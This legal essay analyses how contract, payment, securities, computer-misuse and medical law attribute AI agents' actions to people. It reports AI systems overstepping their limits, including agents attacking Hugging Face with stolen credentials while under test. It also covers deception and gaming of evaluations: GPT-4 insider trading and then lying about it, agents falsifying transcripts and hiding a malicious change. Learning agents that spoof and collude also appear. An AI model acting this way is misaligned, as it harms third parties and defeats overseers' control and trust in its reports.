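Under Article 8, the wholesaler can't rely on an action by the clinic's agent if the clinic could not reasonably have expected the action and the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the clinic did not expect it.

Suppose gloves cost $10 a box and the manager tells the agent to buy 100 boxes, for $1,000, but the agent orders 10,000, for $100,000. The expectation condition is objective, and depends on things like the type of transaction and the parties' past dealings. A small clinic could not reasonably have expected to buy several years' supply of gloves at once. The answer might be different if the agent had done the same thing last month and the clinic had kept using the agent.

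The knowledge condition depends on what the wholesaler could see. If the clinic has ordered about 100 boxes a month for years, an order for 10,000 should have prompted a phone call. If the clinic is a new customer and the wholesaler ships that quantity to hospitals every day, nothing about the order looks wrong, and the clinic has to pay.

Now suppose the agent buys the right number of boxes but pays $10.80 for each, so the clinic loses $80. Prices routinely vary by 8%, and anyone who uses an agent to buy things should expect it to miss the best deal sometimes. UNCITRAL records a view from the drafting that an agent's action is unexpected when the party would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms. An extra $80 hardly meets that test. Even if the manager had set a firm limit of $10, the wholesaler would not have seen it.

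| What the agent did | Expectation condition | Knowledge condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered 10,000 boxes from a regular supplier | Met | Met: 100 times the usual order | The wholesaler cannot rely on the order |
| Ordered 10,000 boxes from a new supplier that often ships that many | Met | Probably not met | The order stands |
| Paid $10.80 a box, with no limit set | Not met | Not met | The order stands |
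| Paid $10.80 a box, over a $10 limit | Arguable | Not met: the wholesaler could not see the limit | The order stands |

Article 8 stops the wholesaler from relying on the order for 10,000 boxes, but does not turn it into an order for 100, so the clinic may win and still have no gloves. The 2005 convention's rule for human typing errors is more precise here, because it lets people withdraw only the mistaken part of a message.

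The wholesaler may also have its own agent, which accepted the order in a fraction of a second. UNCITRAL's guide interprets the knowledge condition as what a reasonable person in the same situation would have known. So a wholesaler presumably can't avoid meeting the condition by having nobody look at the orders, although a court would still have to decide how closely a reasonable wholesaler checks them.

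### How courts have handled machine mistakes and promises

The leading case on mistake is *Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update some of its systems, which cut off its own pricing program from outside market data, and most of the orders on the exchange disappeared. Quoine's software then treated several customers trading with borrowed money as short of collateral and automatically closed their positions at the best available price, which was B2C2's.

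That price was about 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2's programmer had built it in as a fallback for when the program had too little market data. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine's terms described completed trades as irreversible, but it reversed these trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

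Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. No human on either side had known about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority chose the programmer's, from when he wrote the program until the contract was made. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The majority ruled for B2C2, finding that he had written the fallback price to protect B2C2, without foreseeing these events. It also found that the customers were mistaken in assuming that the exchange would work properly, but not about the terms of the trades, so their mistake wasn't enough to void them.

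Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and their circumstances. He thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that the use of computers was no reason to let B2C2 keep the windfall.

The majority's test works because B2C2's program was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. Its programmer chose the price of 10 bitcoin, and a court could ask him why. Nobody at the clinic or the software company chose to order 10,000 boxes of gloves, so asking what the programmer thought about that order wouldn't help a court. Mance's test doesn't have this problem. Article 8 is closer to his approach, because what a party should have known is enough, but Quoine might still have lost under it. The article applies "unless otherwise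 agreed", and a court could read the exchange's rule on irreversible trades as such an agreement.

Promises to customers have produced smaller cases. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a man whose grandmother had died that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. A tribunal in British Columbia awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It rejected what it took to be the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, although commentators often cite it as a contract case. Negligent misrepresentation depends on a failure to take reasonable care, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence.

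By contrast, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China held that a chatbot's promise of compensation did not bind its developer, in a judgment reported in January 2026. A user had asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university and received wrong information. When the user objected, the chatbot replied that its answer was correct and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The court reasoned that software could not form an intention of its own, that the company had not used the chatbot to express the company's intentions, and that the user had no good reason to rely on the promise.

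The two results are compatible. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about things like fares, while the Chinese developer had not set up its chatbot to settle claims. The phrase "for that purpose" in Article 7 of the Model Law would distinguish the cases on the same ground. Neither ruling concerns an agent that bought something for its user. The best-known US lawsuit over a shopping agent, which Amazon brought against Perplexity in November 2025, is about access to Amazon's computers, not whether the purchases bind the customer.

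### Who should bear an unpredictable error

Ayres and Balkin warned that using AI might shield people from liability that depends on intention, and they want the law to judge those people by objective standards. In contract law, this favours strict attribution, which means treating whatever the agent communicates as the user's own communication. The rule makes practical sense because the user chose the agent, profits from it and can quickly set a spending limit, while the seller knows nothing about the agent's instructions. If users could disown surprising purchases, some would falsely claim surprise when the price fell after they bought.

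Strict attribution gives worse results when the seller can see the error. The clinic may have no way to predict that its agent will add two zeros, but the wholesaler can prevent the loss with a phone call. Without relief, a seller could even profit by looking for faulty agents or designing web pages that confuse them. Article 8 handles these cases without much burden on honest sellers, because it applies only if the seller knew or should have known of the error.

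The harder disagreement is about errors that neither side could have noticed. Suppose the agent buys 100 boxes of syringes at a fair price, but in a size the clinic can't use. Under Article 8, the clinic bears the loss. That seems right as a default, because only the clinic could have checked the order against its needs. Businesses can agree on a different rule.

The European Law Institute (ELI), an association that drafts proposals for law reform, is writing contract terms for that purpose in cooperation with UNCITRAL. The draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, dates from May 2026, and the institute has not yet approved it. Parties can define an "unexpected outcome" as an action outside the limits in their contract, an action that the parties could not reasonably have expected,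 or a departure from the settings that the user chose in accordance with the contract. They then choose among four rules for who bears it:

- The user is not bound.
- The user may object promptly, and the two sides review the action together.
- The user must give prompt notice, either to reject the action or to accept it.
- The user may reject the action by prompt notice, and is bound if it gives none.

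These choices affect who is bound by a purchase like the gloves, which the clinic's agent bought at $10.80 despite the $10 limit that the manager had properly set under the contract. Under Article 8, the clinic must pay. If the contract defines unexpected outcomes by the user's settings and frees the user from all of them, the clinic can back out because of an $80 difference, even though the wholesaler didn't know about the limit. Letting the user accept or reject an unexpected outcome creates another risk, because the clinic could check the market before deciding. The rule that silence binds the user limits this risk. Combined with the definition based on reasonable expectations, that rule is probably the safest choice for a seller.

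In July 2026, UNCITRAL's member states told its secretariat to work with the ELI and other expert bodies on such terms, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), an account by observers at the session. The European Commission has been considering similar tools. According to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* (2025), a discussion paper for an October 2025 forum listed integrating the Model Law into EU law, issuing recommendations and drafting voluntary contract terms as options. An outside study due in 2026 was to guide the choice.

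### Consumers: disclosures that nobody reads

Consumers, unlike businesses, can't negotiate a framework contract before letting their agents trade. The law protects them largely by requiring sellers to disclose information, but Christoph Busch objects that disclosure is useful only if a buyer evaluates it. His objection applies even to rules as specific as the wording of an order button. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, an online order button must carry words such as "order with obligation to pay", and a consumer isn't bound if the seller leaves them out. These words are meant to make a person hesitate, but a shopping agent can press the button without its user seeing the label.

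The E-SIGN Act makes a similar assumption. Before a US business replaces paper disclosures with electronic ones, the consumer must consent in a way that reasonably demonstrates that he or she can open the electronic versions. When an agent clicks "I agree", the click demonstrates only that the agent can open them.

The Model Law does not change any of this. Article 9 preserves disclosure duties that exist elsewhere, and the drafters decided against adding a disclosure rule because it would have created separate contract laws for humans and machines. The ELI went further for consumers in 2025, when it adopted model rules on digital assistants. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner describe these rules as much broader than the Model Law because they also cover the contract under which the consumer obtains the assistant.

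EU consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, and this protection still works quite well when an agent places the order. A person whose agent buys an unwanted coffee machine can send it back. The right applies even if nobody read the seller's disclosures, so it partly makes up for the weakness of rules that rely on a person reading them. But it doesn't cover some things an agent could easily buy, including hotel bookings for specific dates and goods made to order.

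### Was the payment authorised?

A consumer stuck with a bad purchase may ask the bank for the money back, and the bank will ask whether the payment was authorised. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from US bank accounts, defines an unauthorised transfer as one "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority", from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition assumes that a thief or some other human made the payment. If an agent spends $900 on the wrong flight, a bank can argue that the agent is a tool, so the consumer initiated the transfer.

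Calling the agent a person wouldn't necessarily help the consumer. Regulation E generally doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorized if it was made by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or login, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. That rule makes sense when a nephew borrows a debit card and overspends. Applied to an agent, it would leave the consumer with the loss from the first error, because notifying the bank only protects against later ones.

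Under EU payment law, whether a transaction is authorised depends on whether the payer consented to it. For most online payments, the bank must also confirm the payer's identity with a code tied to the exact amount and recipient. If the consumer approves each payment this way, a human has at least seen the price. The protection is weaker when the consumer authorises a shop or platform in advance to collect whatever the agent spends, because the consent then covers payments the consumer has never seen.

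For those payments, the EU's second Payment Services Directive already has a rule much like Article 8. Consumers have eight weeks to claim a refund of a payment that the recipient initiated if they had not agreed to an exact amount and the sum was more than they could reasonably have expected, given their past spending and the circumstances. The rule is more generous than Article 8 because the refund doesn't depend on what the seller knew, and it can be applied without a theory of what the agent intended. But it covers only unexpected amounts, so someone whose agent pays a normal price for a flight to the wrong city can't use it to get a refund.

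## Securities trading and computer misuse: whose intent counts

A bank can refund an unexpected payment without working out what anyone intended, but intent matters in a securities fraud case. Suppose the clinic's agent told the share buyer in one of its messages that the device company's sales were rising, when a report in the clinic's files showed them falling. The buyer lost money. To win a fraud case, they must prove scienter, but the clinic's manager did not know that the message existed.

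### What scienter requires

Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, prohibits schemes to defraud and false statements about facts that matter to investors, in connection with buying or selling securities. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that liability requires scienter, which it defined as "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud", so carelessness isn't enough. Appeals courts also accept recklessness, but they mean something close to knowledge: an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading investors so obvious that the defendant must have been aware of it.

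Attributing the statement is fairly easy. In *Janus Capital v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement is the person or entity with ultimate authority over it. Software is neither a person nor an entity, so the clinic presumably made the statement.

The clinic's state of mind is the difficult part, and courts disagree about which employees' knowledge counts as a company's. The Fifth Circuit looks to the officials who made or approved the statement, or supplied the information for it. The Seventh Circuit is more generous to plaintiffs. In *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008), it imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none, and said a court could infer scienter without knowing which executive lied. That inference works because somebody senior at General Motors must have known the sales figures, whereas possibly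 nobody at the clinic knew the relevant facts.

The buyer's best argument is that the manager was reckless to let an agent talk to investors unsupervised. It's a good argument if the manager knew the agent had invented facts in earlier messages. If the agent had not done this before, the buyer faces the same difficulty as the prosecutor in the Law Commission's example of the company whose AI system misled investors.

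A related US rule, Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, avoids the difficulty. It covers fraud in selling securities, and in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) the Supreme Court held that two of its three parts require only negligence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could therefore ask whether a reasonable clinic would have let the message go out. Most courts don't let private buyers sue under this section, though, so it does little for the person who lost the money.

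### Spoofing, and the instructions that convicted Coscia

In market manipulation, a lawful trade and an unlawful one can look identical, whereas a false statement is false whatever its maker was thinking. A big purchase raises the price whether the buyer wants the shares or wants to lure others into buying, but US law punishes only the purchase meant to lure others.

Spoofing is the clearest example. Suppose a trader who wants to sell 10 futures contracts at slightly above the market price places a buy order for 500 contracts just below the market. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their bids. The first trader sells them the 10 contracts, then cancels the order for 500. Congress banned this in 2010, defining spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Honest traders also cancel most of their orders, because prices move and they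 change their minds. An order is a spoof only if the trader already intended to cancel it when placing it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission said in its 2013 guidance that recklessness isn't enough.

*United States v. Coscia* (2017) was the first appeal from a criminal conviction under this ban. Michael Coscia hired a programmer to write two trading programs, which made him about $1.4 million in under three months in 2011. The programs placed small orders on one side of the market and large orders on the other. They cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, when the small orders had traded, or as soon as anyone began to fill the large ones. That last condition suggests that Coscia did not want the large orders to trade.

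The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that acted "like a decoy". The trading records fitted the programmer's account. About 36% of Coscia's small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange were filled, against 0.08% of his large ones. A jury convicted him, the judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction. Coscia wasn't choosing individual orders when the programs ran, but this hardly mattered, since he had decided in advance what they would do and had told the programmer.

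Suppose a firm gives a learning agent a trading account and tells it to maximise profit within certain risk limits. Over many simulated trading days, the agent learns that placing large orders and cancelling them makes money. Its fill rates may look just like Coscia's, but no programmer can testify that anyone asked for a decoy, and the code contains no instruction to cancel an order when somebody accepts it. Prosecutors can prove the pattern but cannot identify anyone who intended to cancel the orders.

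The gap narrows once someone at the firm notices what the agent is doing. If a compliance officer reports the pattern and the head of trading leaves the agent running, a prosecutor can use the head of trading's state of mind. This gives firms a reason not to examine their agents' trading too closely. US courts treat "wilful blindness" as knowledge, but only where a defendant believed that a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A firm that never thought about spoofing falls outside that doctrine.

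### Whether learning traders find these tactics by themselves

In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd put a profit-maximising agent into a simulated stock market. The agent used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn more reward. It learned to spoof without being told to. Byrd then used a program that recognised spoofing to reduce the agent's reward whenever it spoofed. The agent stopped spoofing and remained profitable, but earned less. A firm that could have tested for spoofing and trained it away will find it harder to argue that the spoofing was unforeseeable.

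*Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and Gabriel García-Arenas, 2023) examines when the tactic is profitable. It models a market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell. The more willing the market maker was to risk holding unsold stock, the more often its learning algorithm manipulated the order book. So a firm might change how much its agent manipulates by adjusting a risk setting that seems unrelated to manipulation.

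Collusion can arise without anything like a plan. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied it in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a 2025 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Their simulated market contains a few informed speculators, who know something about an asset's value, and "noise" traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders. If the speculators compete, they trade aggressively and the price soon reflects what they know. If they all hold back, the price reflects less of it and they share a larger profit.

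Each speculator in the study is a Q-learning program. It keeps a table of how much profit it expects from each possible order in each situation, updates the table after every trade, and usually picks the best entry but occasionally experiments. The programs can't communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate. They nevertheless learn to hold back, by one of two mechanisms:

- When there is little noise, a program can tell from the price that somebody has traded too aggressively. It responds by trading aggressively itself, which punishes the deviation, and all the programs learn that restraint pays.
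- When there is a lot of noise, aggressive orders sometimes lose money through bad luck. The programs mark them down and stop trying them, so they never discover that those orders would have paid on average. Since all the programs make the same mistake, they all trade timidly.

Both mechanisms give investors worse prices. A court could perhaps describe the first as a tacit understanding enforced by threats. The second, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity", involves no threat, no understanding and no response to anyone else's conduct, so it lacks the agreement that US antitrust law generally requires.

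In an earlier study of shops setting prices, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues ran two competing Q-learning programs through 1,000 simulations per experiment. The programs typically gained 70–90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. If competing sellers would earn $100 and a cartel $200, the programs would earn roughly $170 to $190. They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach that level, and sceptics reasonably doubted that conditions in any real market would stay the same for so long.

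Language models weaken that objection because they arrive already trained. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, first released in 2024) found that agents built on GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far prices rose above that level. In a 2023 experiment, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a stock trader at a struggling fictional firm and gave it a tip about a secret merger. Although the model had been told that insider trading was forbidden, it traded on the tip in about three-quarters of runs and usually lied about the reason afterwards.

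All of this evidence comes from artificial markets with few participants, and the language models tested are old. It shows that such behaviour can arise without instructions, but not how common it is on real exchanges. Regulators may struggle to find out, since their surveillance systems look mainly for patterns that humans have already used.

### Duties on the firm

Market regulators can also require a firm to control its trading systems, and penalise it for inadequate controls regardless of anyone's intent. The main US example is the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010. Brokers with access to an exchange must have automatic checks that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look erroneous because of their size, price or duplication. The broker must control these checks itself, review them regularly, and have its chief executive certify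 them each year.

Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms, had a software failure on 1 August 2012. A technician installing new software on eight servers had missed one. The new software reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until a counter showed that the order was complete, but engineers had since moved that counter.

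When trading opened, the eighth server began sending orders without end. Earlier that morning, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million getting out of these positions.

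A fraud case would have failed because nobody at Knight intended what happened. The SEC instead used the market access rule for the first time, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty in 2013. The SEC found, among other failures, that Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving its router with those that had come in and did not require a second technician to review the installation, and it could establish both without examining anyone's intent.

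The penalty was under 3% of what Knight had already lost, so other firms learned to be careful from the loss. Learned spoofing creates the opposite incentive because it makes money for the firm until somebody stops it. The checks on size and price may not help either, since each spoof order can be well within the limits. The rule's requirement for controls designed to ensure compliance with other regulations would matter more, but the sanction would have to take away the profits to have much effect.

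The EU's main law on investment markets, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets the details of orders "with limited or no human intervention", so it doesn't assume that a person decides each order. Article 17 requires firms to have resilient systems, trading limits and controls against disorderly trading, and to notify their regulators that they trade this way. The detailed rules require a "kill" function that can cancel every outstanding order, and real-time alerts within five seconds of the event. A person chosen by senior management must also authorise each algorithm, and each substantial update to it, before use. This last requirement assumes that an algorithm changes only when somebody changes it. If an agent learns from every day's trading, it's unclear when its changes amount to a substantial update that needs authorisation.

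EU law goes further on manipulation itself, because under Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation an order can be manipulative if it is likely to send misleading signals about supply, demand or price, whatever the trader intended. A firm has a defence if it can establish that it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. When an agent places the order, the absence of a human trader would hurt the firm instead of the regulator, because the firm has to give a reason for the order and may not have one. Intent is still required in the serious cases that EU countries must treat as crimes.

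Since 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, has required people primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a share-trading algorithm to register as securities traders and pass an exam. Those who supervise that work day to day must do the same. The exam tests their competence, and registration allows FINRA to suspend them. The rule would suit a case like that of Coscia's programmer. But if an agent modifies its own strategy, or an AI system writes the next version, the registered human may have passed an exam on trading rules without knowing what the algorithm now does.

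| Rule | Function it supplies | Difficulty with a learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Attention and control | Spoof orders can pass checks on size and price |
| MiFID II, Article 17 | Attention and control | Unclear when learning becomes a substantial update |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12 | None: it does without a state of mind | Firm may have no reasons to offer in its defence |
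| FINRA registration | Certified competence; someone to sanction | The registered person may not have chosen the strategy |

Regulators have mostly responded to trading agents by applying these rules and issuing warnings. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee gave the most direct warning in April 2025, saying that AI models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, or might manipulate markets without their human managers intending or knowing it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed trading firms' controls and reported in August 2025 that some compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the algorithms they oversaw. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee complained that the UK authorities were taking a "wait-and-see" approach and asked for guidance on which senior managers answer for harm caused by AI.

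In the US, the SEC withdrew a proposed rule on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology in June 2025. FINRA's oversight report that December listed risks of AI agents, including that they may act without human approval, exceed their authority and make decisions that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a human involved, but created no new duty. The European Securities and Markets Authority said in 2024 that a firm's management is responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. That makes management answerable to the regulator, but doesn't establish what a prosecutor has to prove about a manager's state of mind.

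### The same gap in computer misuse law

The problem is worse for computer crime, which has no equivalent of the market access rule. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI did what the statute describes without any human telling them to.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), produced for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs much of what happened. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the exercises were impossible because the specified flaw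 didn't allow a break-in.

Agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated, but some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used it to send over 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to calculate any flag, but believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

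The researchers told each agent to use only the specified flaw, so they plainly didn't ask for an attack on another company. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their tasks. One used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, and gave the change a misleadingly innocent description. If an employee had left that record, a prosecutor would have strong evidence of intent.

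Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. They suggest that prosecutors could use section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the Act, which covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and left the agents an indirect connection to the internet, so recklessness is plausible. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, which is harder to prove, and their argument doesn't resolve that.

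Their two precedents are weak for the same reason. Both defendants meant their software to reach other people's machines, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student who wrote a self-copying program to enter other people's computers. It spread through university and military computers without further direction. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a claim proceed over a software update that Porsche had chosen to send to its customers' cars and that had damaged a car's system.

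British law has a similar gap. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, Mishcon de Reya notes that the Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990 and asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that could cause real-world cyber harm. Such an offence would shift attention from the break-in to the decision to run the test, which people made and can be questioned about.

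OpenAI could be questioned about much of what happened before the attack. On 26 June, agents gained full administrator access to the shared software store. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July. It paused several evaluations, replaced the store with a fresh copy, and approved a restart on 7 July. The message board behind the attack appeared on 8 July. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

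### What California pleaded

California filed that complaint against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports two claims, public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither requires the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's computers.

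A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Blocking a road is the traditional example. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers everyone who relies on computers connected to the internet. Knowledge still matters to some extent, because in a 2017 case about lead paint a California appeal court required proof that the manufacturers knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint. This may be why the complaint alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state applies the mental element to the decision to test, which humans made, rather than to the intrusion.

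California's Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To show that a practice is fraudulent, the state need only prove that OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to deceive the public. A practice is "unlawful" if it violates another law, so if California relied on a computer-crime statute, it would have to prove any intent that statute requires.

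California wants a court order that would change how OpenAI tests its models, and it wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The order would probably matter more than the civil penalty, which is $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control were one violation, 80 of them would cost $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If a court instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face found in its logs, the total would be $44 million.

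OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The same month, four advocacy organisations filed a second lawsuit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The title of that suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), names only a law that doesn't depend on a hacker's intent. Companies whose systems agents have breached would most likely sue for negligence, according to legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Each new incident makes it easier to argue in a negligence case that the next one was foreseeable.

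### Infer the intent, or stop requiring it

Legal scholars have proposed two general solutions. The first, from Daniel Gervais and John Nay, is to infer intent from conduct, using what they call a "phantom agent". Courts already do this with people, since nobody can inspect a defendant's mind, and Coscia's fill rates helped to convict him. This approach would keep the distinction between an order that a trader cancels after the market changes and one that was bait from the start. It would also stop a firm from escaping liability merely because it gave the agent a broad goal and no details.

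The Hugging Face intrusion shows how hard it can be to infer an agent's intent, even from a large record. According to KQED, OpenAI said the models thought Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. METR's investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Whether the access was intentional doesn't depend on which explanation is right, but whether there was intent to defraud might. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and relied heavily on AI systems to read them, including the same model as some of the attackers. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined.

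Similar conduct can also support opposite inferences about intent. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but that a configuration error had given them a connection. Those models may have mistaken their targets for part of the test, while OpenAI's agents recognised that they had gone outside their test. A phantom agent might therefore be guilty in OpenAI's case and innocent in Anthropic's, although the victims had equal reason to complain and both companies had failed to contain their tests.

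A deeper objection is that an inferred intent still has to be attributed to somebody. If a court attributes it to the company, the company could be guilty of a deliberate crime even though all of its employees took care, which is in effect strict liability. And the timid traders in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulation have no intent to infer.

Ayres and Balkin would instead apply objective standards to the people who design, deploy and use AI. A court could presume that these people intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions, or ask only whether they took reasonable care. Evidence about the safeguards, the earlier warnings and the decision to restart is much easier to interpret than an agent's reasoning, and it concerns people who can respond to a penalty.

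US courts have recognized since 1932 that an entire industry can be careless. That year, an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, although hardly any tugs had them. The ruling answers the objection that reasonable care is hard to define when the whole industry does the same thing. OpenAI could argue that it met the normal standard. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on written instructions, to restrain the models they test.

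Intent is harder to remove from spoofing, because little of the offence is left without it. A rule against cancelling too many orders would catch honest market makers, who cancel nearly all of theirs. A better objective rule would require firms to test a learning agent for manipulative patterns before using it and to keep checking afterwards, much as Byrd did. The other serious objection is that careless people rarely deserve three years in prison, and a legislature that removed intent from computer crime altogether could make criminals of researchers whose tests went wrong.

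These objections suggest that the law should keep requiring intent for prison sentences but use objective standards for penalties, injunctions and compensation. EU market abuse law already roughly does this, as does US securities law when the SEC sues. Some states have also barred defendants from arguing that the AI acted alone, but the other side must still prove scienter where the law requires it. The clinic's share buyer would benefit most from a modest reform that let private investors sue for negligent false statements in sales of securities, as the SEC already can. Until then, the buyer's best hope is probably an ordinary state-law claim for negligent misrepresentation, the kind that succeeded against Air Canada over its chatbot's statements.

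## Medical orders: whose licence covers an agent's decision

Medical law usually requires first that whoever gave an order was licensed to give it. This is a simpler test than in a fraud case, where an investor has to show what somebody knew. The clinic's agent has renewed a patient's prescription for sleeping tablets, but it has no licence.

### From the decision to the pharmacy

State law is the first obstacle. Every US state has a practice act that reserves the practice of medicine, including prescribing, for licensed professionals, and unlicensed practice is generally a crime. These acts cover the decision that a patient should keep taking a drug, even if it takes a doctor ten seconds, but not the clerical work around it. The agent could therefore lawfully have prepared the renewal for a doctor to approve and then sent it to the pharmacy, as a receptionist might.

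Section 503(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also allows a pharmacist to dispense a prescription drug only if a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug" has prescribed it or authorised the refill. The Act leaves licensing to the states, so Congress did not have to amend it before nurses could start prescribing.

The clinic's tablets are also a controlled substance, so only an "individual practitioner" acting for a legitimate medical purpose may prescribe them. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors who charge a doctor with unlawful prescribing must prove that the doctor knowingly or intentionally acted without authorisation. If an agent supplied tablets to people who were misusing them, there might be no person who knew that the supply was unauthorised.

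In a hospital, the order would also need a signature. Federal rules for hospitals that take Medicare patients require the ordering practitioner, or another practitioner responsible for the patient's care, to date, time and authenticate every order promptly. The doctor can sign after the order is carried out, as when a nurse gives a drug at 3 a.m. on a spoken order, but the rule assumes that the signature records a decision the doctor had already made.

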